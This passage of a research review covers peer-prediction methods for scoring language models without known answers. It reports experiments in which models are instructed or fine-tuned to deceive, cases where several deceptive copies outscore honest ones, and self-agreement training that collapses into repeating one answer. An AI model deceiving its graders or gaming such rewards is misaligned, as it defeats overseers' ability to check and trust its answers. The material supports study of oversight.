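The benchmark shows a milder version of this problem. Several large models outscored the human reviewers when the predictor had no synopsis or only the abstract. Xu and colleagues think this is because models repeat the strengths and limitations that authors state themselves, while people often don't bother. The human reviewers scored highest once the synopsis included those points.

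Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) are more optimistic about well-informed minorities in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. They use the same score with language models as experts, and argue that an agent who knows more can help predict those who know less. For example, someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but someone who falls for the trick can't help predict the right answer. A reviewer who finds an error could explain why it is easy to overlook, which should lead a good predictor to expect that her peers missed it. A correct answer without an explanation helps only if the predictor can work out the likely mistakes for itself.

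## Can peer prediction grade and train models that may deceive?

An AI judge is of little use unless it can distinguish correct answers from convincing wrong ones. This gets harder as the models it grades become more capable, and harder still if they are deceptive. Peer prediction scores answers without anyone needing to know which are right. Qiu and colleagues tested whether these scores can distinguish honest models from deceptive ones, and whether training on the scores can make a deceptive model accurate again.

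In slides for a talk on this work, Qiu and colleagues start with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is four, though three seems obvious. Someone who knows this can guess that most people will say three, but someone who says three has no reason to expect anyone to say four. An examiner who can't do the maths could therefore ask people to predict each other's answers and trust the best predictors.

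This doesn't work if people lie. If the examiner rewards people both for predicting others and for being hard to predict, their best strategy is to predict honestly but answer the question at random. Qiu and colleagues therefore adapted Schoenebeck and Yu's mechanism, in which participants only answer the question and someone else makes the predictions.

### How the scoring works

Several language models, the participants, answer the same question. Each takes a turn as the source, whose answer is scored, while each of the others serves as the target. The source's score is how much its answer raises the log probability that a predictor model assigns to the target's answer, as in the mechanisms for written reviews. If there are several predictors, the source is scored with each of them. The mechanism can also reward predictors for accurate estimates, as Schoenebeck and Yu's does, but the experiments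 didn't use this reward because Qiu and colleagues expected weak predictors to be honest without it.

Qiu and colleagues leave out the factor of three from Schoenebeck and Yu's payments. This makes the scores more stable but removes the guarantee that honesty maximises the total payment to all agents.

The predictor reads a prompt about two students, Alice and Bob. It sees three earlier questions with both students' answers, which show how Bob tends to write, and then predicts his answer to a new question. The answers include reasoning as well as a conclusion, and the reasoning has the most influence on the score because it takes up most of the text.

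### What the theorems assume

Qiu and colleagues' first theorem assumes that all participants and predictors share a prior. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher average reward, although relabelling answers can give an equal one.

Models trained on different data are unlikely to share a prior, so the second theorem assumes only that the agents' priors are independent draws from one population. A lie designed to exploit one predictor's beliefs should then fail against a large and varied panel. The theorem applies to a version that averages the predictors' probabilities before taking logarithms. It requires the number of participants and the number of predictors each to be at least

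16(I + L)/ε × log((I + L)/ε + K/δ)

Here K is the number of possible answers, ε is the most a participant can gain by lying, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The quantity I limits how strongly any agent thinks two participants' answers are connected, and L limits how much agents can disagree about the probability of an answer. Both are logarithms of ratios.

If a question has four options and every probability the agents use is between 1% and 97%, I and L are at most ln 97, or about 4.57. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula then requires about 7,500 participants and 7,500 predictors. The experiments used at most six participants. The bound may be very loose, but it does not guarantee anything about groups of a practical size.

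Both theorems consider a single participant who decides whether to lie while the others are honest. Neither rules out collusion.

### Retraining a deceptive model

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions in 85 domains from existing benchmarks. They used the known answers only to measure accuracy afterwards. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy.

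To repair the damaged model, they had four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answer questions, one of them instructed to deceive. The only predictor was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters. From its scores they built 120,000 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer to the same question. They then trained the damaged model with *direct preference optimisation*, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. The model regained most of its lost accuracy. It recovered less when an AI judge chose the preferred answers, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

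However, only one of the four participants had instructions to deceive, so most of the preferred answers probably came from honest copies of the undamaged model. The experiment shows that a tiny predictor can pick out such answers, and that a damaged model can relearn from them. It doesn't show that the score can teach a model something new, and the same training made little difference to an ordinary Llama model.

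Qiu and colleagues also tried only one training method, an *offline* one in which the pairs were fixed in advance. Reinforcement learning, unlike this method, would let the model try out answers and find ones that raise the score without being better.

### Telling honest answers from deceptive ones

In the evaluation experiments, honest and deceptive participants were copies of the same model with different instructions. The deceptive ones had to give false but very convincing answers. Another step removed any admission that an answer was false. The participants were Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 27B, and the predictors and judges had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters.

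Judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction got better at separating honest from deceptive answers as the participants grew larger relative to the predictor, and it still worked when they were over 100 times larger. Only one pairing had a gap that large, Gemma 2 27B and the smallest predictor, which differ in size by a factor of 200. Adding participants helped, and so did combining several predictors, especially when the smaller ones got more weight.

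The pattern also held for MisleadLM, a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without instructions to deceive. But all the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and the deceptive ones had at most 27 billion parameters.

Qiu and colleagues explain the advantage of weak predictors by comparing the predictor to a juror, the target to a defendant and the source to an informant. A juror as capable as the defendant can work out most of the answer alone, so the informant's testimony matters little. A weaker juror has to rely on the informant, so honest testimony helps more and false testimony does more damage.

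Mutual information is symmetric, so their other argument, that well-informed sources help predict poorly informed targets but not the reverse, can't hold for a predictor with correct probabilities. If Alice's answer makes Bob's four times as likely, then Bob's makes Alice's four times as likely, and both earn ln 4. So with only two participants, such a predictor would always give them equal scores, and any difference comes from the predictor's errors.

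Qiu and colleagues tested pairs like this, using an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model. The honest copy scored higher on between 44% and 81% of questions, depending on the models. Smaller predictors were not always better. With Qwen2.5-7B as the predictor, the honest copy scored higher on 66% to 81% of questions, even though no participant was larger than the predictor, compared with only 44% to 70% with Qwen2.5-3B.

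### When the scores favour lies or mistakes

In a larger group, an ideal predictor rewards participants for having a lot in common with the others, so a participant's score depends on how many of the others are deceptive. With four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, a single deceptive participant scored lower than the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, they scored higher than the honest ones. The deceptive participants didn't have to communicate for this to happen, because they were copies of one model with the same instruction to deceive.

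A 360-million-parameter predictor did better. It still favoured the honest participants when half the group was deceptive, but gave mixed results when three out of four were. Overall, a participant would have earned more by switching from deception to honesty, whatever the others were doing. In their slides, though, Qiu and colleagues suggest only a large and varied group as protection against collusion, which they describe as closer to a heuristic than a robust solution.

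Honest answers can also be wrong. In another test, Qiu and colleagues measured the correlation between scores and correctness for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

| Size of predictor or judge | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
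| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest predictor, wrong answers scored higher on average than correct ones, and the largest judge did better than any predictor. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations between a continuous score and a yes-or-no outcome are usually low. That could explain why the correlations are small, but not why some are negative.

One possible reason is that surprising answers score higher when the predictor is good. Suppose the predictor gives each participant a 95% chance of answering a question correctly and a 5% chance of making one particular mistake. If one participant makes this mistake, the chance that another does rises to 50%. The mistaken participant scores ln 10 = 2.30 if the target made the same mistake and −0.64 otherwise, for an average of 0.83. A participant who is right averages only 0.007, because the predictor already gave the correct answer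 a high probability. By the first theorem, both participants still do best by reporting what they believe.

Now suppose a weak predictor can't tell which of four options is correct, so it starts each at 25% and raises whichever one the source chose to 80%. The correct participant then averages 1.10, and the mistaken one averages −0.08. This would explain both the success of small predictors and the negative correlations of large ones, but Qiu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

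If this explanation is right, small predictors work because they reward answers that resemble those of other participants, as output agreement does. To address the related worry that their method just measures similarity to an honest majority, Qiu and colleagues repeated the test with three honest and three deceptive participants from different model families. Small predictors still did better, so the method probably doesn't always need an honest majority. But even in a balanced group, honest answers may resemble each other more than deceptive ones do, since a question has more wrong answers than right ones.

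The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.66 in science, technology, engineering and maths, and 0.33 elsewhere. It was 0.82 in biology, 0.80 in maths and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A developer who used the method to rank models on general knowledge might therefore get the order backwards.

### Models that check another model's answers

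In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used Kong's determinant payment to score language models that judged answers as correct or incorrect. One model, the generator, is told to answer a question correctly or incorrectly. Several others, the *discriminators*, each judge whether its answer is correct. The discriminators are scored against each other, and the generator earns a reward if their majority verdict matches its instruction. The method adjusts how likely the models are to choose each answer or verdict, without retraining them.

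The experiment used three discriminators with about 7 billion parameters each. The table compares their majority vote under this method with the best of four simpler ways of ranking answers, and with the most accurate discriminator on its own:

| Benchmark | Best single discriminator | Best simpler method | Peer elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 90.4% | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.9% | 78.0% | 87.0% |
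| MMLU | 62.7% | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 17.4% | 18.1% | 22.5% |

On ARC-Challenge, which has school science questions, the gain is 9 points over the simpler methods but only 4 over the best discriminator. Much of the improvement came from the two weaker discriminators, which rose from below 60% to 86%. On GPQA, which has graduate-level questions with four options, even the improved result is below the 25% expected from guessing.

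None of the simpler methods rewards the same three discriminators just for agreeing with one another, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the determinant reward and how much from letting the models influence each other.

Chen and colleagues prove that the discriminators' behaviour converges to an honest equilibrium. But they assume this behaviour starts close to honesty and stays there, which a developer is supposed to ensure by starting with a suitably fine-tuned model. The proof therefore gives little assurance about models that are already deceptive. They also assume conditional independence, on the grounds that the discriminators run separately. Running models separately prevents them from copying each other's verdicts, but they may still have learned the same mistakes.

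### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Researchers have also trained models with a simple form of output agreement in which the peers are the model's own other attempts. The model answers the same question many times, the most common answer becomes the reference, and each attempt that matches it earns a reward.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in this way on three sets of maths problems, with 32 attempts per problem. At its best, the trained model's accuracy on new competition problems was about double the untrained model's. On two of the three sets, it did about as well as a model trained with the correct answers.

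On the third set, which was harder, accuracy rose for 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This is the constant-answer equilibrium from earlier sections, which the model reached through training alone. The same thing happened on one of the easier sets when training ran longer.

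Accuracy can rise at first even if the model learns nothing new. Suppose a model's most common answer is correct on 60 of 100 questions, and it gives that answer 60% of the time. On the other 40, its most common answer is wrong, and it gives the correct answer 20% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 44%. If training makes it always give its most common answer to each question, its accuracy rises to 60%, but it is now always wrong on the other 40.

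*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority reward drives a model towards its most likely answer, whether or not that answer is correct. According to *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026), training on a fixed set of answers resembles a race between the leading ones. Luck affects which answer wins, because the same random attempts determine both the reference answer and the rewards. Real training can still do better than in the example, because what the model learns from one question may help with others. Shafayat and colleagues found that the majority answer itself became more accurate.

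Majority rewards often produce large gains. Mehrish and Vascon (2026) tested seven models on five benchmarks in *CoRE* and found an average gain of 20.4 percentage points. Their own method, which can sometimes recover a correct answer that only a minority of attempts gave, averaged a gain of 21.7 points.

But in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that training without correct answers worked for Qwen models on maths and science, but not for Llama models. A Llama model succeeded only after fine-tuning on worked examples of reasoning, and more pre-training on maths helped further. The paper also cites work in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes helped as much as correct ones. Some of the gains may therefore have little to do with whether the majority was right.

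Other researchers have seen similar declines. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that the majority's accuracy fell sharply during training for all three Qwen models tested on one set of maths problems. A version that also used rephrased questions remained stable. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training before the collapse, which requires a small set of questions with known answers.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment subtracts agreement between answers to different questions, so a model would gain nothing by giving every question the same answer. The model could still settle on a different wrong answer to each question. To prevent that, the peers would need to make different mistakes.

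### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using models from several companies might seem to solve this problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often pairs of models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong:

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
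| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Pairs of models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. Even after allowing for these similarities, more accurate models shared more errors than less accurate ones. If this trend continues, better models will be less independent as peers.

Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since a plausible wrong option will draw answers from models that have nothing else in common. The cause doesn't matter for peer prediction, because conditional independence fails either way.

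The measure also leaves out how often two models are wrong together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides the number of questions on which both models give the same wrong answer by the number on which at least one is wrong. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of questions, both are wrong on 10%, and they give the same wrong answer on 6%. Kim and colleagues' measure would be 60% (6/10), and the second measure would be 20% (6/30).

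Qiu and colleagues' first theorem doesn't require independent errors, so a model that sincerely holds a common misconception still does best by reporting it. But the developer may then reward the misconception, and methods that infer accuracy from agreement will overestimate how accurate the models are. Suppose the observers in the running example are language models that all give the same verdict on a random half of the items, as if they were one observer, and judge the rest independently. Their error rates are still 10% and 30%, but the formulas for learning error rates from reports would estimate them at 5% and 10%. Under correlated agreement, the models' average reward would roughly double, from 0.115 to 0.229, with no gain in accuracy.

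More recent tests have found the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on a benchmark of Colombian law and found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

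*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models, from a different company, on 46 questions from GPQA. All four models got six of the questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to repeat it across attempts, so a developer could not have spotted these errors by checking for inconsistent answers. The sample was small and not all of the comparisons were statistically significant, but agreement between the companies' models did not guarantee a correct answer.
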